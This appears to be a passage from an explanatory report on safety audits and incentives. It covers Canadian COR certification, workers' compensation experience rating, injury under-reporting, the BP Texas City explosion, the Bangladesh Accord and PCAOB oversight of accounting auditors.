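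A certificate lasts three years. Larger employers need an external auditor in the first year, but a trained employee can do the audits in the next two. In British Columbia, employers with fewer than 20 workers can have their own employee do the audit every year. Alberta employers with up to ten workers assess themselves and send the result to their certifying partner.

### Who checks the COR auditors

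WorkSafeBC's *Quality assurance*, a guide from British Columbia's workers' compensation insurer, sets out several layers of checks. The certifying partner reviews every audit report and sends it back if it has errors or omissions. This review covers only the paperwork, so it probably won't catch an auditor who described an unguarded saw as guarded.

Each year the partners also audit 10% of the auditors on their lists, to see whether they follow the code of ethics and write consistent reports. If the choice is random, an auditor has about a 35% chance of going ten years without a check. BCCSA assures companies that the results of these checks won't affect their certificates or rebates. That probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also gives them less reason to avoid lenient auditors.

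The insurer, WorkSafeBC, has a more promising check. Every year it reviews data on all certified employers and shortlists those with warning signs, such as a safety violation or a high injury rate. It can then order a verification audit, which is similar to a full recertification audit, and an employer whose safety system fails can lose its certificate. WorkSafeBC therefore uses injury rates, an outcome measure, to help decide which audits of safety processes to recheck.

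BCCSA, or someone it appoints, carries out the verification audits of its own members, so it would be checking certificates that it had helped to approve. WorkSafeBC audits each certifying partner at least once every three years, which should help. Alberta's rules have a similar weakness. They bar consultants from auditing a safety system they helped to build, but allow a certifying partner to help build a company's system and then review the audit.

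### The rebates and how employers lose them

British Columbia refunds certified employers 10% of their basic insurance premium. In BCCSA's example, a company with a payroll of $2 million and a rate of $4 per $100 of payroll pays a premium of $80,000 and gets $8,000 back.

An employer can lose the rebate and still keep its certificate. According to WorkSafeBC's *Incentives*, an employer loses the rebate for any year in which it commits a safety violation that leads to a conviction or an administrative penalty. It also loses the rebate if it fails to report its payroll. The insurer delays its decision on the rebate while it is investigating an incident or considering enforcement. BC Forest Safety Council's *COR Incentive* also lists suppressing injury claims as a reason for losing the rebate.

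Alberta's refunds depend partly on injury costs. *Partnerships in Injury Reduction (PIR)*, a guide from the provincial insurer, WCB-Alberta, lists a refund of 10% in the first year of certification and 5% in each later year. An employer can get up to 20% by reducing its claim costs or by doing much better than its industry, and the insurer uses whichever measure gives the largest refund. WCB-Alberta's *PIR refund results* (2026) forecasts refunds of about $106.5 million for 2025, or roughly $10,400 on average for each of 10,212 certificate holders. Some large construction and oil companies also require contractors to hold a certificate to bid, and being able to bid may be worth far more than the refund.

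Alberta tightened its rules for certified companies in July 2011. A death, a serious injury or two stop-work orders within a year can now lead to a formal review, according to the Alberta Federation of Labour's *Alberta tightens guidelines for COR-holding companies*. The province withholds the company's rebate during a review or while safety charges are pending. A reviewed company must write a plan to improve, and if it has further problems within two years, it must pass an external audit or lose its certificate.

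In the seven years before that change, only four companies lost their certificates after failed audits. According to the Alberta Federation of Labour's *Ratchet up workplace safety enforcement*, the province's auditor general found in 2010 that half of the employers who persistently broke safety law still held valid certificates and had elevated injury rates. In a follow-up report, the Auditor General of Alberta (2016) found that the labour department had obtained assurance that certificates were properly issued and maintained.

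### What happened to injuries in Alberta

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) compared changes in injury rates at 14,377 certified Alberta firms and 11,338 uncertified ones between 2000 and 2015. It matched firms on characteristics such as industry and size, and an uncertified firm could be matched to more than one certified firm.

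The rate ratio for lost-time injuries was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 0.88), meaning certified firms had 14% fewer of these injuries than they would have had if their rate had changed in line with the uncertified firms' rate. For disabling injuries, which include both lost-time injuries and those that keep a worker on the job but on modified duties, the ratio was 0.97 (0.94 to 1.00), a reduction of only 3%.

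An earlier report on the same firms, *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018), found that even after matching, firms that later became certified started with a disabling-injury rate about 8% higher than the others. A relative fall of 3% would leave their rate about 5% higher. Their lost-time injury rate started about 2% higher and ended about 12% lower. The report concludes that COR audits are good at identifying lower-risk firms, but this conclusion fits the lost-time figures much better than the disabling-injury figures.

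The effect also varied by industry. Lost-time injuries fell by 25% in manufacturing and 20% in transportation, but certification had no clear effect in oil and gas. The researchers suggest that uncertified oil and gas firms may have held other safety certificates, which would make the comparison less useful. They also suggest that audits may work better in factories because conditions there change less, so what an auditor sees on one day is more typical of the year.

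McLeod and colleagues warn that certification may have been a marker for other things that reduced injuries. They had no data on firms' past inspections, penalties or safety culture, so they couldn't match firms on these factors. A firm that had just hired a good safety manager could look identical in their data to one that hadn't.

### Fewer injuries or fewer days off

If certification prevented all kinds of disabling injury equally, the two rate ratios would be about the same. The gap suggests that some injured workers who would otherwise have stayed home were given modified duties instead.

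Alberta's overall injury rates give a sense of the scale. *2010 Occupational Health and Safety Data Analysis* reports 1.41 lost-time claims and 2.67 disabling-injury claims per 100 person-years. Applied to 10,000 workers for a year, the ratios give these results:

- Lost-time injuries fall by 14%, from 141 to about 121, or 20 fewer.
- Disabling injuries fall by 3%, from 267 to about 259, or 8 fewer.

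On these figures, about 12 of the 20 lost-time injuries that disappeared would have turned into injuries with modified duties. This is only a rough illustration, because certified firms don't have the same injury rates as the whole province. The confidence interval for disabling injuries also ranges from no fall to a fall of 16, so the estimate of 12 could be as high as 20 or as low as 4.

McLeod and colleagues couldn't distinguish between two possible explanations for this. Certification might make injuries milder, so that a worker who would have broken a wrist only sprains it. Or injuries might be just as severe as before, but the employer now offers a worker with a sprain light work instead of sending them home.

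The second explanation is plausible because Alberta's programme encourages employers to give injured workers modified duties. WCB-Alberta lists less time away from work among the programme's aims, and it gives larger rebates to employers with lower claim costs. Modified duties can be good for injured workers, who may recover just as well while earning a normal wage. But a buyer who sees fewer lost-time injuries may wrongly conclude that fewer people are getting hurt.

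The gap was much smaller in later years:

| Period | Lost-time injuries | Disabling injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 12% lower | Higher |
| 2006–2010 | 12% lower | 2% lower |
| 2011–2015 | 21% lower | 13% lower |

At the same 2010 rates, the falls in the last period would mean about 30 fewer lost-time injuries and 35 fewer disabling injuries per 10,000 workers. Modified duties can't explain that pattern, because total disabling injuries fell by at least as much as lost-time injuries did. The American study supports this, since cases with job transfers or restrictions fell along with the total. Certification, or something that came with it, probably prevented some injuries, though probably fewer than Alberta's 14% figure implies.

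### Audit scores and injuries

McLeod and colleagues also looked at whether scores above the pass mark were related to injuries, using certification audits at 9,221 Alberta firms from 2006 to 2015. All the firms had passed, but those with lower scores generally had more injuries.

In British Columbia's construction audits, too, firms that scored between 96% and 100% had clearly lower injury rates than those that just reached 80%, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019). Six of the audit's 14 elements accounted for most of the difference, most notably how firms investigated and reported incidents and how they assessed and controlled hazards.

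This result is encouraging for company-pays audits, because the scores contained information about safety even though the companies chose and paid the auditors. The result doesn't show that the auditors were strict, since generous scores can still rank firms correctly. An auditor who knows about a firm's recent injuries may also give it a lower score, which would produce some of the link between scores and injuries even if the rest of the audit were useless.

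Among Alberta's smallest employers, however, audit scores had no association with injuries, and certification itself had little or no effect. Almost half of their audits scored 100%, and a score shared by so many firms can't show which of them are safer.

One obvious possible explanation is that these employers assessed themselves. Small firms also have less money and expertise to run a formal safety system, and their version of the audit has fewer requirements, so a perfect score is easier to get. The study can't show which of these matters most.

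After the evaluation, Alberta planned a simpler certificate for small employers and a new audit that would adjust to a firm's size and risk. A simpler form would save small firms time, but it wouldn't show whether their scores were accurate. Alberta could check that by sending outside auditors to a random sample of these firms.

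## What a bad result costs the audited company

Passing an audit can earn an employer a reward, such as the premium rebates that come with Canada's Certificate of Recognition. Rebates give employers a reason to want the certificate. Whether employers also have a reason to want an auditor who finds faults depends on how much undetected faults would harm them.

Suppose a factory has a press with no guard. A guard costs $20,000 and would prevent an injury that has a 10% chance of happening each year and costs $300,000 in treatment and lost wages. If the factory pays for its own injuries, the missing guard costs it $30,000 a year on average. An auditor who points it out saves the factory $10,000 in the first year and $30,000 in each later year, so the manager should want a thorough audit.

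Now suppose an insurer pays for every injury and charges all factories the same premium. The guard still costs $20,000, but it no longer saves the factory anything. If a buyer who brings in $100,000 a year in profit insists on a clean certificate, a bad finding also puts that profit at risk. The manager is now better off with a lenient auditor, although the press is just as dangerous.

A company that pays for its own accidents therefore has less reason to drop an honest auditor. In the earlier model of the auditor's choice, this lowers q, the probability that an auditor who reports honestly loses the client, even if the rules for auditors don't change.

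What triggers the penalty also matters. If a company loses money whenever an auditor finds a fault, it will want fewer findings. If it loses money when someone gets hurt, it will want fewer injuries, or at least fewer recorded injuries. If it loses money only when it fails to repair a known fault, it can let the auditor look without risking a penalty, provided it can afford the repair.

Charging companies for harm works only if the harm is common enough for managers to expect it and small enough for the company to pay for. A firm worth $10 million can lose at most $10 million, even if it causes a $1 billion disaster.

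### A worked premium under experience rating

Workers' compensation insurance charges many employers for harm through experience rating. The insurer starts with a standard rate for the industry. At $4 per $100 of payroll, an employer with a payroll of $2.5 million would pay $100,000 a year. The insurer then multiplies this by a factor called the experience modification, or mod, which compares the employer's past claims with those of similar employers. Evans (2021) gives the basic US formula:

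M = (Ap + W × Ae + (1 − W) × Ee + B) ÷ (E + B)

The formula splits each claim at a threshold. Ap is the total of the parts of the employer's actual losses below the threshold, and Ae is the total of the parts above it. E is the loss expected from an employer of that size and industry, and Ee is the part of E above the threshold. W is a weight between 0 and 1, and B is a constant that limits swings in the mod.

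Suppose the threshold is $20,000, E is $150,000 over three years, Ee is $90,000, W is 0.2 and B is $50,000. These are invented but convenient numbers, and they give the following premiums:

| Claims over three years | Mod | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | $61,000 |
| One claim of $100,000 | 0.79 | $79,000 |
| Exactly the expected losses | 1.00 | $100,000 |
| Five claims of $20,000 | 1.11 | $111,000 |

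Five small claims raise the premium much more than one large claim with the same total cost. This makes sense if the aim is to predict future losses, which Evans gives as the purpose of experience rating. A single large claim may be bad luck, whereas five claims suggest a pattern.

The weight given to an employer's own record depends on its expected losses, as in Pennsylvania's rules (PCRB's *Section VI Rating Procedure*). A workshop that expects one claim in ten years has shown very little by going three years without one. The rules also limit how much of the cost of any single accident counts, so premiums respond mostly to ordinary injuries and much less to the size of a disaster.

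In the example, each extra $20,000 claim adds $10,000 to the yearly premium. A claim usually stays in the calculation for three years, so it costs the employer $30,000 in all. The employer can save that $30,000 by preventing the injury or by keeping it off the record. Even if the employer quietly pays the worker's $20,000 costs itself, it saves $10,000.

### Fewer injuries or fewer claims

The evidence that experience rating reduces recorded injuries is fairly good. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* rated it as moderate. The Workers' Compensation Insurance Rating Bureau of California (WCIRB) compared employers that had newly qualified for experience rating with unrated employers of similar size and industry. Three years after the first group's rating took effect, its claim frequency had fallen 17% more than the unrated group's. The bureau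 has a stake in the system, but its comparison is reasonable. Because it measured claims, though, it can't show whether fewer injuries happened or fewer were reported.

An older study, *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, used a less direct test. When benefits for injured workers go up, workers have more reason to claim, but employers with strong experience rating also have more reason to prevent injuries. Larger firms tend to have stronger experience rating, so their injury rates should rise less than those of smaller firms. Data from 25 US manufacturing industries for 1972 to 1979 supported this prediction for the frequency of all injuries, but supported it less strongly for another injury measure. Large firms also differ from small ones in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

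Ontario sharply strengthened experience rating in 2004, but the change applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) followed 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007. Several kinds of claims fell after the change, but in line with longer-term trends.

Canadian HR Reporter's *Is experience rating hurting prevention efforts?* reports that claims also shifted from those with time off work to those without, with no significant change in the total. Tompa thought this suggested less severe injuries and less time off. But employers may simply have brought injured people back sooner on light duties, as some Alberta employers with certificates seem to have done. Tompa and colleagues acknowledge that firms may be managing claims and costs.

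A company can also move dangerous work off its record by giving it to a subcontractor or a temporary employment agency. Mansfield (2012), presenting a review of the research, listed how experience rating affects both practices as a question for future study. If a builder subcontracts its roofing, its premium may fall even though just as many roofers are injured in falls.

### Injuries that never reach the record

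Some injuries are missing from the figures. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments Made Using Data* cites a study that linked individual cases in six US states between compensation claims and the government's survey of employers. The compensation systems had missed more than 180,000 lost-time injuries, the survey had missed almost 340,000, and about 69,000 were in neither.

Researchers can estimate how many injuries are missing from two lists by how much the lists overlap. Suppose one list has 800 injuries, another has 600, and 400 are on both. The second list includes half of the injuries on the first. If it includes half of all injuries, the true total is 1,200. The two lists together contain 1,000, so about 200 are on neither. This assumes that an injury missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. But an employer that hides an injury from its insurer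 will probably leave it out of a survey too, so the estimate is likely to be too low.

Missing claims don't always mean that an employer suppressed them. *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia* cites a national survey in which 35.9% of injured workers had received compensation in 2010, compared with 80% of those whose injuries kept them off work for more than a week. Many people presumably don't bother to claim for a cut finger. Serious injuries are harder to hide and workers have more reason to claim for them, which makes them a safer basis for rewards and penalties.

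Safety bonuses can discourage reporting even when managers don't ask anyone to hide injuries. Suppose each of 200 workers gets $500 if the site goes three months without a recorded injury. A worker who reports a sprained wrist costs the other 199 a total of $99,500 and has to keep working with them.

Evidence on fear of reporting comes from the oil company BP. After the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, surveyed workers at the company's five US refineries. Among operators, 46% at Texas City, 50% at Toledo and 7% at Cherry Point disagreed that managers cared more about correcting hazards than about assigning blame after an incident. The bonus schemes at all five refineries shared a broad framework, so the difference probably has more to do with local management than with the bonus.

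The Baker Panel warned that tying pay to injury counts can discourage reporting. BP's own investigators had the same concern about Texas City, although they found no direct evidence that anyone had deliberately under-reported.

An outside auditor can compare the injury log with first-aid records, sick leave and private interviews. A company that hides an injury should also lose much more than one that records it. In the premium example, the employer gained $10,000 by hiding a claim. If the employer has a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $100,000 to outweigh that gain on average.

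### When injury counts can show a change

Even an honest count may reveal very little, though it can be informative at a site with many injuries. Suppose a site expects 150 injuries a year and cuts the underlying rate by 30%, so it now expects 105. If injuries occur independently, a site that hadn't improved would record a count that low by chance less than once in 5,000 years. The managers can therefore be fairly confident after a single year that something has changed.

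A site that expects five injuries a year can't show the same improvement. With no change in safety, it has a 27% chance of recording three or fewer, which looks like an improvement of at least 40%. If it cuts its injury rate by 30%, it still has a 27% chance of recording five or more. It would need 30 years to record as many injuries as the larger site does in one.

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) calculates how uncertain the usual US injury rate, the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), is. TRIR is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly per 100 full-time workers a year. Five injuries in a million hours give a TRIR of 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 2.34. A buyer who prefers a contractor with a rate of 0.9 to one with 1.2 may be choosing at random.

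Hallowell and colleagues also analysed monthly records from ten construction companies and concluded that changes in the rate were 96–98% random. They needed at least 100 months of data to make reasonable predictions. Their stated total of 3.26 trillion worker-hours can't be right, because over 15 years it would mean about 11 million full-time workers at each company. The confidence intervals don't depend on that total, but the error is a reason for some caution about the findings from the company data.

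The number of disasters observed is usually zero. If a site has a constant yearly risk r, the probability of no disaster in n years is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n site-years with no disasters, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

A refinery that has gone 20 years without a major explosion could still have a yearly risk as high as 15%. Five refineries with clean records for ten years have 50 site-years between them, which lowers the upper bound on yearly risk to 6%. To show that the risk is below one in 1,000 a year, a company would need 3,000 site-years without an explosion. The same calculation applies to rare AI incidents, if the risk stays constant. But sites and systems change, so many of the older years may be weak evidence about the present risk.

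### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid flowed into a drum with an open stack, shot out and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), everyone who died was in or near contractors' trailers. BP had put some of the trailers as close as 121 feet from the unit.

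In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" recordable injury rate to a senior executive. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 might be the best ever too. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the source for these details, also shows that leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. That 52% increase is too large to be chance, though it could reflect much better recording of leaks.

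Injury rates mostly count slips, falls and cuts. Preventing an explosion depends on process safety, which includes sound pipes, working alarms and competent operators. A campaign to make workers hold the handrail can reduce falls without affecting any of these. The Baker Panel found that BP had mistaken better injury rates for evidence of process safety, which gave its executives "a false sense of confidence".

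BP's bonuses encouraged the same mistake. Cost categories made up 50% of the refinery's bonus formula and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the formula's only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, which leaves out deaths. Three people died at the refinery in 2004, and BP still increased the site's bonuses. A vice-president said executives had considered stepping in but hadn't, because injury rates had improved.

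BP's own auditors had already found much of what was wrong, but managers lost little by leaving the findings unresolved. In 2003 the auditors reported that the refinery's equipment was in poor condition and that no one intervened when safety tasks stayed overdue. The site's leader was disappointed, because many of the problems had "shown up before". Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of that went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. In 2004 the refinery also adopted a goal of cutting maintenance costs by 25%.

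BP commissioned the Baker Panel at the CSB's urging. The panel included a union safety expert, and BP could comment on the facts but had no control over the final report. The report was severe, so a company can evidently pay for a review that condemns it. The deaths of 15 people, scrutiny from a federal agency, and BP's public promise to act on the findings helped make this possible.

Injury rates may be useful in some industries despite what happened at Texas City. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between injury rates and deaths in construction, but SHP's *Safety metrics* cites mining research, based on a very large dataset, in which injury measures helped predict deaths. One possible reason for the link in mining is that the same falling rock or moving vehicle can either bruise or kill a miner, whereas a slip on a refinery staircase has little in common with an overfilled tower.

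### Leading indicators

Rather than wait for disasters, a company can measure the things that normally prevent them. These measures, called leading indicators, include the share of equipment inspections done on time and the share of safety repairs completed by their deadline. Lagging indicators count failures that have already happened, including small leaks and near misses.

In the five years before the Texas City explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups. Nobody reported these events, and managers didn't review the computer records that showed them. A manager could have seen a trend in the start-ups, whereas explosions are too rare to show one.

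The CSB recommended new standards for such measures, and the American Petroleum Institute issued one in 2010, with a third edition in 2021. The standard has four tiers. The top two count larger and smaller releases of hazardous material and are suitable for public reporting. The lower two are for use inside the plant and cover demands on safety systems and how well a site keeps up inspections and other routines.

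Bonuses affect these indicators too. Texas City completed 95% of its process safety tasks on schedule in 2002, but only 79% in 2004. The manager in charge said the rate had fallen since the refinery dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. Putting it back would probably have raised the number of completed tasks, though not necessarily their quality.

Leading indicators are only a partial remedy because most of them are process evidence. Before the explosion, workers had ticked off critical steps in the start-up procedure without doing them, so a count of completed checklists would have shown no problem. An auditor or inspector therefore has to test a sample of the valves and alarms.

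Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, propose that observers look for hazards with enough energy to kill, such as a suspended load or a deep trench, and record whether a proper control is in place. A site might have only two serious injuries a year but hundreds of these hazards, so this measure can show a change much sooner than counting injuries.

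### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,138 workers, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Accord on Safety*. The building housed factories that made clothes for export. For two decades, brands had relied on monitoring they controlled. The Clean Clothes Campaign, which represents workers' interests, complained that this system had no transparency, no role for unions and no binding commitments.

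Brands and unions then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement. It began with 40 brands, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, and had 220 brands by July 2015 (International Accord, *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*). The Accord hired its own chief safety inspector and other staff. Each brand paid according to how much it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. The factories neither chose nor paid the inspectors, so they couldn't shop for lenient ones.

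A factory had to repair the faults inspectors found, and brands had to make sure it could afford the repairs. If the factory refused, the brands had to stop buying from it. A factory that ignored a blocked exit could therefore lose many of its customers at once.

Unions could also bring a complaint against a brand that broke its promise. A committee of brand and union representatives, chaired by someone from the International Labour Organization, heard the complaint first. Either side could then appeal to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, according to The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord*. In 2017 the court allowed complaints against two global brands to proceed, according to Socialism Or Your Money Back's *Centre court for Bangladeshi workers* (2017). Both cases ended in settlements.

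Since June 2020, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, or RSC, has run the inspections with staff inherited from the Accord. By 30 June 2026, it had verified repairs for 81% of 156,325 hazards in 1,773 factories, according to its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Factories said they had fixed 88%, so roughly 11,000 repairs were waiting for an inspector to confirm them. Inspectors had recorded 60,413 of the hazards on return visits, so a single inspection followed by a certificate would have left those off the list.

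The share of findings verified as fixed was much lower for boilers, at 13% of 23,871, although factories reported fixing 73%. Regular follow-up visits for boilers began only in June 2025, so much of the gap may be due to a backlog of checks. Inspectors had also found critical defects in 641 boilers, all of which factories had either corrected (51%), temporarily shut down (36%) or permanently shut down (13%).

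The repair rates show that binding consequences can get many faults fixed. They don't show how many lives the repairs saved, because the Accord didn't assign factories at random and building collapses are too rare for yearly counts to reveal an effect. About 30,000 hazards still lacked a verified repair. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reported dramatic gains in building safety but substantial delays, partly because new factories kept joining.

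Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) pointed out that the original agreement named no governing law, no legal seat for arbitration and no ordinary set of arbitration rules. If a brand refused to take part in arbitration, it wasn't obvious which court could make it. The agreement also covered only factories that supplied the brands that had signed, so it might not have protected workers at other factories nearby.

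Factory owners objected too, and their legal challenges threatened the Accord's ability to operate in Bangladesh, according to IndustriALL, a union federation that signed it. The RSC gave the industry a share of control alongside brands and unions. This probably makes factories more willing to cooperate, but it also means the inspected industry now helps run the inspections. The brands' duties to the unions remain legally binding, which limits how far the RSC could soften its work without a dispute.

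The present agreement took effect on 1 November 2023 for three years and renews automatically for another three. On 30 September 2026, a month before the first term ended, International Accord counted 248 brands, 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers in the Bangladesh programme. The signatories have also widened the complaints system from health and safety to all workplace matters, and planned to extend it to every covered factory from May 2026, according to Just Style. A similar programme now operates in Pakistan, where the Ali Enterprises factory burned three weeks after it received its certificate.

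## Who checks the auditors and when government inspects instead

Brands and unions ran the Bangladesh Accord, so they could supervise the inspectors whose reports they relied on. Most people who rely on an audit cannot supervise the auditor, so they depend on someone above the auditor to check its work or on a government inspector to inspect the workplace directly.

### The layers above an auditor

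An accreditor typically reads an audit firm's procedures, checks its staff's qualifications and watches a few audits. It can catch a firm that sends untrained people or has no rule on conflicts of interest. But auditors who know someone is watching will probably take more care than usual, and a firm with excellent procedures can still do a careless audit.

A reviewer can also read the auditor's working papers, which are the notes and evidence behind the auditor's conclusions. Suppose an auditor reads five training records and concludes that all 400 press operators at a plant are trained. The reviewer can see that five was too few, but the papers won't show whether the auditor made something up.

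A backcheck can catch invented results, as in Gujarat, and British Columbia's insurer can order a repeat of a whole safety audit. But repeating an auditor's work costs more than reading the files, and conditions may have changed since the first visit.

Discipline, loss of licence and lawsuits punish bad audits but seldom reveal them. If a regulator reviews one audit in ten and catches half of the bad ones it reviews, a bad audit has a 5% chance of being caught. In the earlier example of the auditor's choice, that chance was too low for even a $2 million loss to make honesty more profitable.

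Taking away a licence can be too heavy a penalty to use. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, the five largest accounting firms became four. The remaining firms know that if a regulator closed another, many large companies would struggle to find an auditor.

Lawsuits come only after someone suffers a loss, and courts often limit who can sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for mere carelessness, partly because the firm might then owe money to an unlimited number of strangers. An injured worker who sued a safety auditor would also have to show that a careful audit would have led the employer to fix the hazard.

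### Enron and the PCAOB

Enron, a Texas energy company, used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. It went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents that a reviewer would need as evidence.

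The large accounting firms reviewed one another's work until 2002. That year, after the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as an independent watchdog for auditors of public companies (Mondaq, *House Committee Votes to Abolish Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*). The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller firms once every three years (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, 2025).

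PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes a review of parts of 64 of the firm's audits. Inspectors chose 48 because of their risks and 12 at random, and a team looking at emerging problems chose the other four. In three audits, Deloitte hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In one of these, it hadn't tested any controls over the prices that a consumer goods company used to record revenue in some of its business units.

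None of the 24 randomly selected audits in 2024 and 2025 were deficient. All the deficient audits came from the risk-based selections. But with only 24 random audits, the true deficiency rate could still be as high as 12%.

The inspectors see the papers the auditor kept and the company's public disclosures, but they have no direct access to the company's managers or books. They can find that the auditor lacked good grounds for calling the accounts accurate, but they often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong. The law also keeps criticisms of an audit firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix them, but investors may rely on its audits for a year without knowing about the problems.

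### Falling deficiency rates

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
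| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Auditors of brokerage firms did much worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, is sceptical. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that earlier trends would have put the Big Four's 2025 rate at 14% to 17%, and that a fall as large as the actual one would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times.

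Kramer suspects that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. Audit firms see a draft report, can ask the PCAOB to remove findings, and can then appeal to the SEC. The PCAOB dated all four reports the same day in 2025, but in 2026 the dates were spread over nine weeks, with EY's report last. The PCAOB's new chair and the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on such appeals, both used to work at EY. Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

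The new board can't explain all of the improvement, because the PCAOB's acting chair had already reported better preliminary results in 2025, before the new chair took office in February 2026. The PCAOB also warns that its mix of inspections changes, so rates aren't necessarily comparable between years. If it published the number of draft findings it dropped for each firm, outsiders could at least tell whether the final stage made much difference.

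### The PCAOB's present position

The PCAOB is still operating, but it came close to abolition in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved its work to the SEC. *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (Blocker, 2025) explains how Senate budget rules blocked the move.

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members and approves its standards and budget, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC staff preparing in case PCAOB is eliminated*. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the members. Canadian Accountant reports cuts of 9% to the budget, about 5% to staff and roughly half to board members' salaries. Penalties fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

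In 2024 the PCAOB told the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. It has since proposed dropping that requirement (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). But in November 2026 it created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

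The PCAOB could lose its power to fine auditors if the ruling in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) extends to them. The Supreme Court held in that case that people have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks fines for securities fraud. The SEC can take such cases to federal court, but the PCAOB has no legal power to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Audit Watchdog's Future at Risk After Supreme Court's SEC Ruling* (2024).

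Two accountants have asked a court to stop disciplinary cases in which each faces expulsion from the profession and more than $1 million in fines (New Civil Liberties Alliance's *John Doe v. PCAOB Plaintiffs Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025)). In June 2026 an appeals court ruled that one accountant couldn't sue anonymously (King & Spalding's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Denial of Pseudonymity in Constitutional Challenge to PCAOB* (2026)). The ruling didn't settle whether the disciplinary system is constitutional.

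### Random inspections in California

A government can also send its own inspectors instead of relying on auditors. Their effect on injuries is hard to measure because they often visit after an accident, when injuries would probably fall anyway.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these with 409 uninspected workplaces of similar size in the same industry and region. They counted workers' compensation claims instead of using employers' injury logs because inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, which can make injuries seem to rise.

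Levine's 2012 testimony to Congress gives the results for business growth alongside those for injuries:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of injuries | −9.4% | −16% to −2% |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | −40% to −8% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

(The published limits for injuries and costs appear to be logarithms, so the table converts them to percentages.)

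The drop in injuries seemed to last at least five years. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Credit ratings didn't suffer. The evidence against job losses is fairly strong, because the confidence interval for employment rules out all but a very small fall. The evidence against lost sales is much weaker, since a fall of 8% would fit the data.

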